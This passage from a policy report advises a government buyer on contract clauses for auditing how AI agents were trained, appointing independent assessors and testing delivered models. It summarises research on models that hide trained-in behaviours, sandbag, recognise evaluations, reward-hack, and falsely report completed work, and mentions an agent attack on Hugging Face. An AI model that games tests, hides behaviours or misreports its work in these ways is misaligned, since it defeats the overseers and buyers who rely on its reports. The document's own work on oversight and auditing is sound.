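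Cryptographers consider the underlying mathematics sound, so the likelier weakness is in what a developer chooses to prove. If a programming mistake leaves out an equation, the system can accept proofs of false statements. Most existing systems also prove a simplified version of the calculation, because they cannot handle the rounding that chips do. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties its proof to a fixed list of training data, so the proof fails if the developer swaps in other data, skips an update or changes the settings. But a proof would still succeed if the declared grader rewarded confident lies. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such proofs generally hide the data and the model but reveal the training method, which is often the secret developers care about most. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would keep the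 method private too.

Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot read, and sign a statement of which program ran. A developer could run its graders this way and give the assessor signed evidence of the code. Xia and colleagues point out that the assessor then has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the sealed area. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to break the protection. In 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors by attaching a cheap device to the memory connection. Chip makers generally don't design their products to withstand such attacks, and a developer that trains in its own data centre has the physical access they require.

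In a simpler arrangement, available now, the assessor writes a script and both sides read it. The script then runs on the developer's systems and releases only an agreed result, such as "graders that received reasoning: 3 of 2,000". Lawfare describes a similar demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit. This method suits facts that code can check. It depends on the developer running the script on the real records, which the weekly hashes help to confirm.

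An AI model could extend this to questions that need judgement by reading all 10 million episodes and reporting only the number of bad ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that AI systems could do such confidential work within one to four years. It also warned that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy, and that text in the records could manipulate it. The assessor can measure part of this risk by planting 100 known bad episodes in the records. If the model finds only 60 of them, the assessor has reason to doubt a low count.

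## Appointing a third-party assessor

The audit clause gives an assessor access to almost any training record, but it doesn't specify who the assessor is, what the assessor may publish or how certain the assessor must be. A developer that dislikes an audit could use any of these gaps to weaken it, so the agency should close them before signing the contract.

### Why the agency should not do the checking itself

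Using an assessor keeps the developer's secrets out of the agency's files. It also gives the agency access to people who know how graders fail, which it would need for only a few weeks per model. An assessor that audits regularly can also compare developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, came from a pilot study of risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

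Sharing an audit would also save money. Under the audit clause, the developer gives each audit up to 100 hours of its staff's time. If 50 customers had the same clause, the developer could spend 5,000 hours per model answering nearly the same questions 50 times. A single $300,000 audit split among those customers would cost each of them $6,000. Cloud companies already commission one security audit and show the report to all their customers. But a developer that commissions the audit also chooses the auditor. The agency can keep its own assessor and still get part of the saving by letting the assessor reuse work it has done on the same model for another buyer.

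Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies may be premature. Companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Training clauses avoid part of this problem, because an assessor can check whether a grader received the model's reasoning but has no comparable way to check that a model will never scheme. The agency should ask the assessor only about facts about training that it can check, and should not read a good report as an opinion that the model is safe.

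### Who chooses and who pays

The earlier clauses call for an assessor that both parties approve, so a vendor can reject every strict candidate until the 60-day notice period for a new model runs out. Current practice favours developers even more. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts see as a threat to independence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

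An experiment with factories suggests how much this can matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 of these factories and randomly chose about half for a different system, which ran for two years:

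1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. They tended to report figures just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

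The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. A dust reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a grader. AI assessors do sometimes publish conclusions that are unwelcome to a developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

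Still, the agency can copy most of the Gujarat system cheaply. The parties can list at least three acceptable assessors before they sign, while both want the deal, and draw one by lot for each model. A second assessor can then reread a random 100 of the episodes the first one read, without seeing the first one's answers. At 15 minutes an episode and a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, that costs $3,750. If the first assessor had passed every episode but 2% were bad, the second would have an 87% chance of reading at least one bad episode.

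The agency pays for the audit, so the assessor doesn't depend on the vendor for its fee. But the vendor must repay the agency if the audit finds a breach, which gives the agency a reason to want that finding. The assessor should therefore get a fixed fee whatever it finds, paid from money the agency deposits with a third party before work starts.

An assessor can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Its *Updates* list about $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026. But METR accepts free access to models, and NPR found that it had disclosed in a report that this access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Accenture has a more ordinary conflict. Its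 AI business, Faculty, is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the company, and Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. The contract should require assessors to disclose free services as well as fees, and should exclude any that sell the developer something else.

The list of candidates will be short, because few organisations have the skill. Reuters says a rule is under discussion that would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, and the list would be shorter still if developers adopted it. The agency can apply that rule to the individuals on the team and leave the organisation free to work elsewhere. METR already separates its staff in this way. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic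 on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. According to METR (2026), its policy has six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

The agency should also ask about each candidate's computer security, since the assessor's notes could be nearly as valuable to a competitor as the records. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR API key for public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

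### What access and how much time

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, explains what the company thinks an evaluator needs. It starts with expertise and independence, including owning no equity in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the other two requirements, which are freedom to publish and enough access to learn how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, as Reuters reported the same day:

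| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, minus redactions that it may publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff see | Much the same as the second tier |

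The six METR employees in the third tier have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of its models). According to Clubic, Anthropic is worried about leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but Anthropic will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it.

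The agency could accept similar exclusions, because none of its clauses depends on architecture and it doesn't need to see other customers' data. An exclusion for legally privileged material needs more care. If a developer discovers that graders received reasoning and asks its lawyers to run the investigation, it may claim that the whole file is privileged. The contract should state that a log or bug report does not become privileged because someone sent a copy to a lawyer.

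The agency cannot rely on METR's embedded team as its assessor, because that team assesses risks for the public and has no obligations to Anthropic's customers. The agency can still cite the arrangement in negotiations, since a developer that gives six outsiders nearly the same access as its own staff will find it hard to argue that no outsider can safely read a grader.

Access can also be much narrower. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Reuters adds that the original plan was for two days, and that the researchers received a more complete set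 of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they pointed out gaps.

An agreed list of questions does less harm in a contract audit, because the training clauses are already a list of questions and the assessor may open any other record it needs to check the schedules. Late records are a bigger danger, because if grader inputs arrived on day 50 of the agency's 60, the assessor would have ten days to find anything wrong. The contract should give the agency an extra day for each day a record is late.

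Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a standard way to describe an evaluator's access to the model, information and time. Time is often the scarcest of the three. NPR found that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release, then got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

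For each successor model, the agency's assessor would need about 890 hours: 600 for the audit, 250 for counting reward hacks, 17 for reading honesty training data and 25 for the second assessor's check. This excludes writing and running the honesty test. Four people could do the work in under six weeks, leaving about three weeks for drafting. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR held about 15 interviews and remained highly uncertain. The agency's questions are narrower, so a similar amount of work should give firmer answers.

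### What the assessor may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

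The October arrangement gives METR more freedom than that. Anthropic can't veto a report and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

An earlier agreement gave Anthropic broader redaction rights. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement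 reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

His defence is reasonable for a public report, but the agency could do little with a similar one, because a court would want the facts behind the conclusion. A developer will most want to redact facts about its training, so the assessor should produce two versions. The agency's copy should include every fact needed to prove a breach, and the public copy can leave out agreed categories such as grader code and the contents of environments.

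An assessor with internal access can also notice when a developer's public account is more confident than its private one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two and added that it seemed plausible the company exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out most of the doubt. A vendor could fill in the agency's schedules the same way, so the assessor should compare them with the developer's internal accounts.

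An assessor may also soften its own report. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, but say they removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. According to Reuters, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced some of their judgement calls. That worry is sensible for groups that depend on invitations, but the agency's assessor has a contractual right of access. Requiring a one-word answer for each clause also leaves the assessor less room to adjust the tone.

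Brundage and colleagues recommend giving developers a structured opportunity to point out factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. One possible protection is to publish both the original and updated versions of the assessment with an appendix on the differences, as METR did for its review of the February risk report.

### How certain the assessor should be

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels differ in how much the assessor takes on trust. Their cost estimates are loose, but the levels differ greatly in what they could tell a buyer about training:

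| Level | Length and estimated cost | Evidence about training | What it could show about a training clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Mostly the developer's own statements | Whether those statements conflict with the documents supplied |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, parts of the training data, computing records, interviews | Whether the sampled graders and runs complied |
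| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All the training data, detailed logs, and computing records that are hard to forge | Also whether the developer left out a major run |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Also whether the developer deliberately hid a fairly small run |

Level 2 is the lowest level at which an assessor gets evidence about training beyond the developer's own account. The assessor still assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving it and that the parts it sampled are typical of the rest. The agency's audit uses the same kind of evidence, but scripts let it test all 2,000 graders rather than a sample. It costs much less than a level 2 audit because it covers a few clauses about one model rather than a company's broader safety practices.

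The agency's estimate may also be too low. At $150 an hour, 890 hours come to about $134,000, less than half the lowest estimate for level 1. That rate may not cover the assessor's tools, its security, or the time it needs to learn a developer's systems. A budget of $300,000 for each of the three models would come to $900,000, or 3% of the contract price.

Auditors in other industries describe their confidence as "limited" or "reasonable". The agency can ask the assessor for numbers instead, such as the chance that the vendor would have failed the reward-hack count if 2% of high-scoring episodes had been hacks. The assessor should also state when its findings expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For a training clause, the simplest rule is to tie the report to the hash of the model's weights, so it stops applying when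 the weights change.

### What the law and the White House accord add

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026, commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The document is one page long and, as Reuters notes, does not say how the reviews should work. It is also voluntary, so a customer can't enforce it.

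The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them, according to NPR. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report auditors' misconduct. Before the agency completes its list of assessors, its lawyer should check whether state law requires assessors to register, or already requires the developer to commission an audit that the assessor could use.

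Existing duties to report incidents do not replace an assessor. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Giving graders the model's reasoning in 8% of episodes would be even further from that definition.

### An appointment clause

> 1. Schedule 8 lists at least three assessors that both parties accept. For each Covered Model, the buyer will draw one by lot with the vendor present, and will draw again if that assessor declines. After signature, neither party may remove a name unless the assessor breaks paragraph 2 or 3.
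> 2. An assessor may not own shares in the vendor or the developer, or sell either of them any other service, during the audit or in the two years before it. It will disclose every payment, free service and early access to a model that it has received from either. No member of its team may take a job with either for a year after the report.
> 3. Only a named team may see the developer's records. During the audit, its members will not work for or assess a competing developer, or share what they learn with colleagues outside the team.
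> 4. The buyer will deposit a fixed fee with a third party before the audit starts. The assessor will receive it on delivering the report, whatever its findings. If the assessor can reuse work it did on the same model for another buyer, it will agree to a lower fee.
> 5. For each day the developer is late in supplying a record, the buyer will have one more day to decide whether to accept the model.
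> 6. A second assessor, drawn by lot from the rest of Schedule 8, will reread 100 of the first assessor's episodes without seeing its answers. The report will state how often the two disagreed.
> 7. The assessor will compare this contract's schedules with the developer's internal accounts of the same facts, and will report any difference that would matter to a reasonable buyer.
> 8. The vendor and the developer will have five working days to point out factual errors in the draft. The assessor will decide what to change and attach a list of the changes they requested.
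> 9. The buyer's copy will include every answer, every breach and the facts needed to prove it. The assessor may publish a second version. The developer may remove from it only the kinds of information listed in Schedule 9, and may not remove an answer or the number of breaches. The assessor may state how much the developer removed and whether it agrees with the removals.
> 10. For each training clause, the assessor will answer "yes", "no" or "not determinable". "Yes" means that the vendor passed every check that the contract requires. "No" means that it failed a check or that the developer refused a record. "Not determinable" means that the evidence never existed, that the developer deleted it before this contract required it to be kept, or that no available method can settle the question. For each "not determinable" answer, the assessor will explain what evidence would have settled the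 question.

A vendor will probably object most to counting its refusal to provide a record as a "no", although the audit clause already counts a missing record as a failure. Brundage and colleagues support a similar rule, in which auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and say other kinds of audit already do this. They also want a fair way to settle disputes, so the parties could let an arbitrator decide within a week whether a refusal was justified.

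Paragraph 9 lets the assessor disclose more under the audit clause, and a vendor may ask to keep the report private. If the agency has to concede something, it should agree not to publish the report but keep its own unredacted copy. Other buyers would not be warned, but the agency could still prove a breach.

### A model report

The assessor's report on the agency's second model might begin like this:

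> This report covers Model 2, with the weights hash in Schedule 1, and lapses if that hash changes. Four people worked on it for 890 hours. The developer refused no records and supplied one nine days late. The second assessor disagreed with us about 2 of 100 episodes. We found no important difference between the schedules and the developer's internal accounts. This copy contains no redactions. The developer removed environment names from the public copy, which does not affect any answer.

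The answers follow:

| Training clause | Answer | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| No grader received reasoning, apart from reported accidents affecting up to 0.1% of episodes | Yes | A script tested all 2,000 graders. One received reasoning and scored 5,000 episodes, or 0.05%. The vendor reported it within the 14 days allowed. |
| Graders did not score false reports of completed work above truthful ones | No | The false message won by more than the permitted margin in 7 of 200 sampled environments. The limit is 4. |
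| At most 10 rewarded hacks in 1,000 high-scoring episodes | Yes | We found 6. |
| Schedule 3 lists every process that set or changed the weights | Not determinable | The weights at the end of each listed run match those at the start of the next. But the chip log shows 4% more computing time than the listed runs used. The developer attributes this to failed experiments, and we cannot confirm that. |

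The assessor's report follows METR's practice of describing access and redactions at the start, and it should also list the non-public evidence the assessor used. In its review of the February risk report, METR listed a version of that report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

A "yes" means only that the vendor passed the test in the contract, not that nothing went wrong. With 6 hacks in a sample of 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 1.3%, so it could be above the 1% that the limit suggests. The parties accepted that uncertainty when they chose the sample size, so the assessor should not call the result doubtful because of it.

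For now, assessors will probably have to answer "not determinable" in every report when asked whether Schedule 3 is complete, because ruling out a hidden training run takes at least the third assurance level. The agency should be suspicious of an assessor that answers "yes" after six weeks' work.

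## What the buyer can learn by testing the delivered model

If the developer refuses the audit clause, the assessor has no grader code or episode logs and will have to answer "not determinable" for nearly every training clause. But the agency can still test the delivered model on any task it chooses.

Tests can show whether the model behaves as the vendor promised. They are much weaker evidence of whether the developer trained it as promised, because different training can produce the same behaviour. A model whose graders received its reasoning in 8% of training episodes may report its work as truthfully as one whose graders never did. False reports can also occur in a model whose graders were faultless, perhaps because it picked up the habit in pretraining.

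### From a test score to a training fact

The strength of a test result as evidence about training depends on how differently models that comply with the clause and models that breach it would score. Suppose that before testing, the agency thinks there is a 20% chance that the vendor has breached a particular training clause. It then runs an honesty test. The pass rates below are invented:

| Possible breach | Compliant models that pass | Breaching models that pass | Chance of breach after a pass | Chance of breach after a fail |
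|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders received reasoning | 95% | 90% | 19% | 33% |
| Graders scored false reports above truthful ones | 95% | 40% | 10% | 75% |

Of 100 hypothetical vendors, 20 breached the clause, and 18 of those pass the test. The other 80 complied, and 76 of them pass. So 18 of the 94 vendors that pass, or 19%, are in breach. A pass therefore lowers the agency's estimate of the chance of a breach only from 20% to 19%.

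The test is more useful for the clause on false reports because the training that clause covers should directly affect the behaviour the test measures. Civil courts usually ask what is more likely than not, but a 75% chance of a breach might still not prove one, because nobody has measured the pass rates behind that figure for real vendors, and the vendor could dispute every one. A failed test is a good reason to inspect the graders, and doing so can settle whether the vendor breached the clause.

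Inspecting how a model was trained can also reveal things that testing it misses. Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) found that behaviour tests mostly missed a hidden loyalty that a check of the training data could detect.

### How much a tester needs to see

A tester can learn more by looking inside the model as well as at its answers. Goyal and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do an auditor's job, and varied three resources:

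- **Access.** The probe saw only the model's output, or also the probabilities behind it, or also the numbers computed inside the model's layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.
- **Queries.** The probe learned from more or fewer of the model's responses.
- **Computing power.** The probe itself was larger or smaller.

They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
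|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a developer that passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to inner layers |
| Detect lies | 4 open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Access to one inner layer |

In the task about swapped responses, a probe with access only to the classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, the same as guessing, no matter how many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, access to the last inner layer added 0.06, and access to the first inner layer added 0.05. A developer that used a better-behaved model to answer the agency's test questions would be cheating in a different way, but a tester who saw only the answers would have a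 similar problem. The agency's tests should therefore look like ordinary use to both the developer and the model.

In the lie detection task, access to the inner layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no inner layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and one inner layer scored 0.92. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one inner layer scored 0.98. An agency that can get only one concession on access should probably ask for the inner layer nearest the output.

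But the probes were trained on models that lied because a prompt told them to. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model changes its answer because the user seems to intend harm, two models' scores fell to about 0.5. More training data often made these results worse, perhaps because the probes had become too specialised. The agency's agent would more likely lie to make its work look finished than because a prompt told it to, so a detector that does well on instructed lies may be of little use.

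None of the three tasks involved determining how a developer trained a model. Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights and training data to future work.

### Finding traces of training

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game came closer to the agency's problem. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the audited model had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score outputs during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs.

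*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried to work out a model's objective without being told it, and three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts and read answers did not. Most buyers are in the second team's position. With only four teams and one model, this is weak evidence of how often either kind of team would succeed.

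*Diff Mining* recovers part of the answer without the training data, by comparing a model's next-word probabilities before and after extra training. On an open copy of Anthropic's model, the comparison found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language name "Kotlin". The agency could ask for the same comparison whenever the developer updates its model. The developer would have to supply next-word probabilities from the old and new versions, but not the weights.

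Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the tested model to continue.

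The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A buyer who finds nothing therefore can't tell how reassuring that is without knowing how the developer trained the model, which is what the buyer was trying to find out.

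Having the model write the user's side of a conversation did reveal something about its training. A model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like the users in its training. With this technique, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model was trained, but rarely did so through ordinary chat. Commercial products usually don't let customers generate the user's side, so a testing clause has to ask for this access.

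Tools that look inside the model did worse here than the best tools that only send it text, which seems to conflict with the results on lie detection. This is partly because the AI investigator used its tools badly, never using a simple text-continuation tool in two thirds of the attempts where it had one. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that they planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a habit that emerges during a long RL run.

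Testers can also wrongly accuse a model of underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could on some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. After 160 hours, the testers had caught one of the two underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly instead of one, still below the two and a half that random guessing would average.

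The most useful test in that game was to train each model on a single correct answer. This brought both guilty models up to their full ability but also improved some harmless ones, so the testers could not rely on it to identify the guilty models. The result comes from one team testing models built to fool it. Even so, a contract that treated a suspicious test result as proof of a training breach would sometimes penalise a vendor that had complied.

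### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens all of these tests, and the newest measurements suggest that it is increasing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little or no information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A buyer therefore can't tell from the 43% figure whether to adjust the card's other scores up or down.

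OpenAI compared six models in a safety test and in similar real work. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, the models stated in their reasoning that they were being tested, Infobae reports. Their guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more. The test measured whether models heed warnings. Models that guessed this succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would call for the opposite behaviour, succeeded 22.8% of the time. The test tasks only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

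Testing with real work makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, but not impossible. OpenAI warns that a model can spot a simulation built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated replies from its tools are inconsistent. The agency will have to replace identifying details such as names and case numbers in its benefit records before using them as test tasks, and the model could notice a date of birth that no longer matches a pension claim.

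If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is poor evidence that it hasn't detected the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to write a particular kind of annotation more often in settings that looked like tests. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The difference in how often it wrote the annotation in test and real settings was still 7.0%, and in a smaller model it was 65.3%.

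Li and colleagues instead measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked directly, and they recommend publishing that score beside the results of safety tests. In each commercial family they studied, the newest model scored highest. They assume that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The agency's assessor already makes this measurement under the clause on honesty training and can do the same for any other test.

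A model's behavior can change abruptly from one generation to the next. In the trap task described earlier, the line about a benchmark sharply cut Fable 5.2's cheating but made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of a wider set of trap tasks. At first the few cases the graders flagged looked like grading errors, because the model's account of its work seemed fine, but the code showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. Whoever judges the agency's tests should therefore compare the agent's report with the log of what it did.

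Evaluators disagree about how much buyers can still learn from testing. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that people are losing the ability to evaluate how models act when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them, according to NPR. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluations are still among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Both can be right, because most of the other evidence is in records that developers keep private.

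### Three thousand trials without a failure

Before accepting a model, the agency could give the agent 3,000 ordinary tasks and count its false reports of completed work. If there are none, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. This follows from the formula used earlier for sampling episodes, which gives a 5% chance of seeing no false reports in 3,000 trials when the true rate is 0.0998%. When a test finds no false reports, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same upper limit.

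A rate of 0.1% may still matter. If the agent does 200,000 jobs a year, it could make up to 200 false reports a year and be consistent with a perfect test. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the agent's real work, and that the judge catches every false report. The result can be much weaker if any of this is untrue:

| Problem | What 3,000 clean trials show |
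|---|---|
| The judge misses half of all false reports | The rate is below 0.2%, not 0.1% |
| The agent recognises 2,400 of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those | The rate in work it does not recognise as a test is below 0.5% |
| The trials are 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task | The agent fails at fewer than about 9.5% of such tasks |
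| 2% of real jobs involve a fault that no trial included, and the agent makes a false report in half of those | Nothing about those jobs, which alone put the real rate at 1% |

The last problem is the hardest to fix with a better test, because the agency can't test for a fault it hasn't thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested. The agency can get around this by also checking finished jobs. If 1% of finished jobs have false reports, a random sample of 1,000 will contain more than three of them about 99% of the time. The agent is also less likely to treat real jobs as tests.

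A contract should not require a perfect score. A good agent that makes false reports in 0.03% of jobs has only about a 41% chance of completing 3,000 trials without one. If the contract allows up to three false reports, that agent passes about 99% of the time, while an agent with a rate of 0.3% passes only about 2% of the time. The higher limit gives the agency less certainty, because three false reports in 3,000 trials show only that the rate is below about 0.26%.

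These are ordinary tasks, unlike the 500 impossible ones in the clause on honesty training, which are designed to elicit misreporting. A bad score on those 500 tasks is a breach because the vendor promised a score. Here the agency uses the agent's behaviour as evidence about training, so a bad result should give the assessor access to the relevant training records.

### A testing clause

> 1. The buyer and the assessor may test any Covered Model at any time and may keep their tasks secret. If they rely on a failure, they will show the vendor the full log and stop using that task.
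> 2. During tests, the vendor will supply the same weights, system prompt, tools, filters and settings that the buyer's staff use. It will not try to identify test accounts or treat them differently, and neither it nor the developer will train on the tasks.
> 3. The agent makes a false report if it says it did work that its log shows it did not do, or if it leaves out a failure that a reasonable user would want to know about.
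> 4. Before the buyer accepts a new or changed Covered Model, it will give the agent 3,000 different tasks, chosen at random from the kinds of work in Schedule 10. It may repeat the test after any change to the system prompt or tools.
> 5. Twice a year, the buyer will check 1,000 of the agent's real jobs, chosen at random.
> 6. A trigger occurs if the test in clause 4 or the check in clause 5 finds more than three false reports. A trigger also occurs if the model's next-word probabilities on 200 fixed prompts move outside the range in Schedule 10 and the vendor has not given notice of a change.
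> 7. A trigger is not itself a breach of a training clause. Within ten working days of a trigger, the vendor will ensure that the assessor receives the grader code, the grader inputs and ten high-scoring episodes from each of the 20 environments that the assessor chooses as most like the failed tasks. If the trigger is a change in probabilities, the assessor will instead receive the records of all training since the buyer accepted the model. If the developer refuses, the assessor will answer "no" for the training clauses concerned.
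> 8. For testing only, the vendor will give the assessor next-word probabilities, the numbers computed in at least one inner layer, the previous version of the model, and a way to have the model continue plain text or write the user's messages.
> 9. Passing a test does not waive any training clause.

Paragraph 1 resembles the GSA clause, in which GSA reserved the right to test with its own undisclosed benchmarks. Under paragraph 1, however, the vendor knows the pass mark in advance, sees the failures and can challenge them. The agency should still run the test once on the first model before it sets the limit of three, since neither side may know how often the agent makes false reports in ordinary work.

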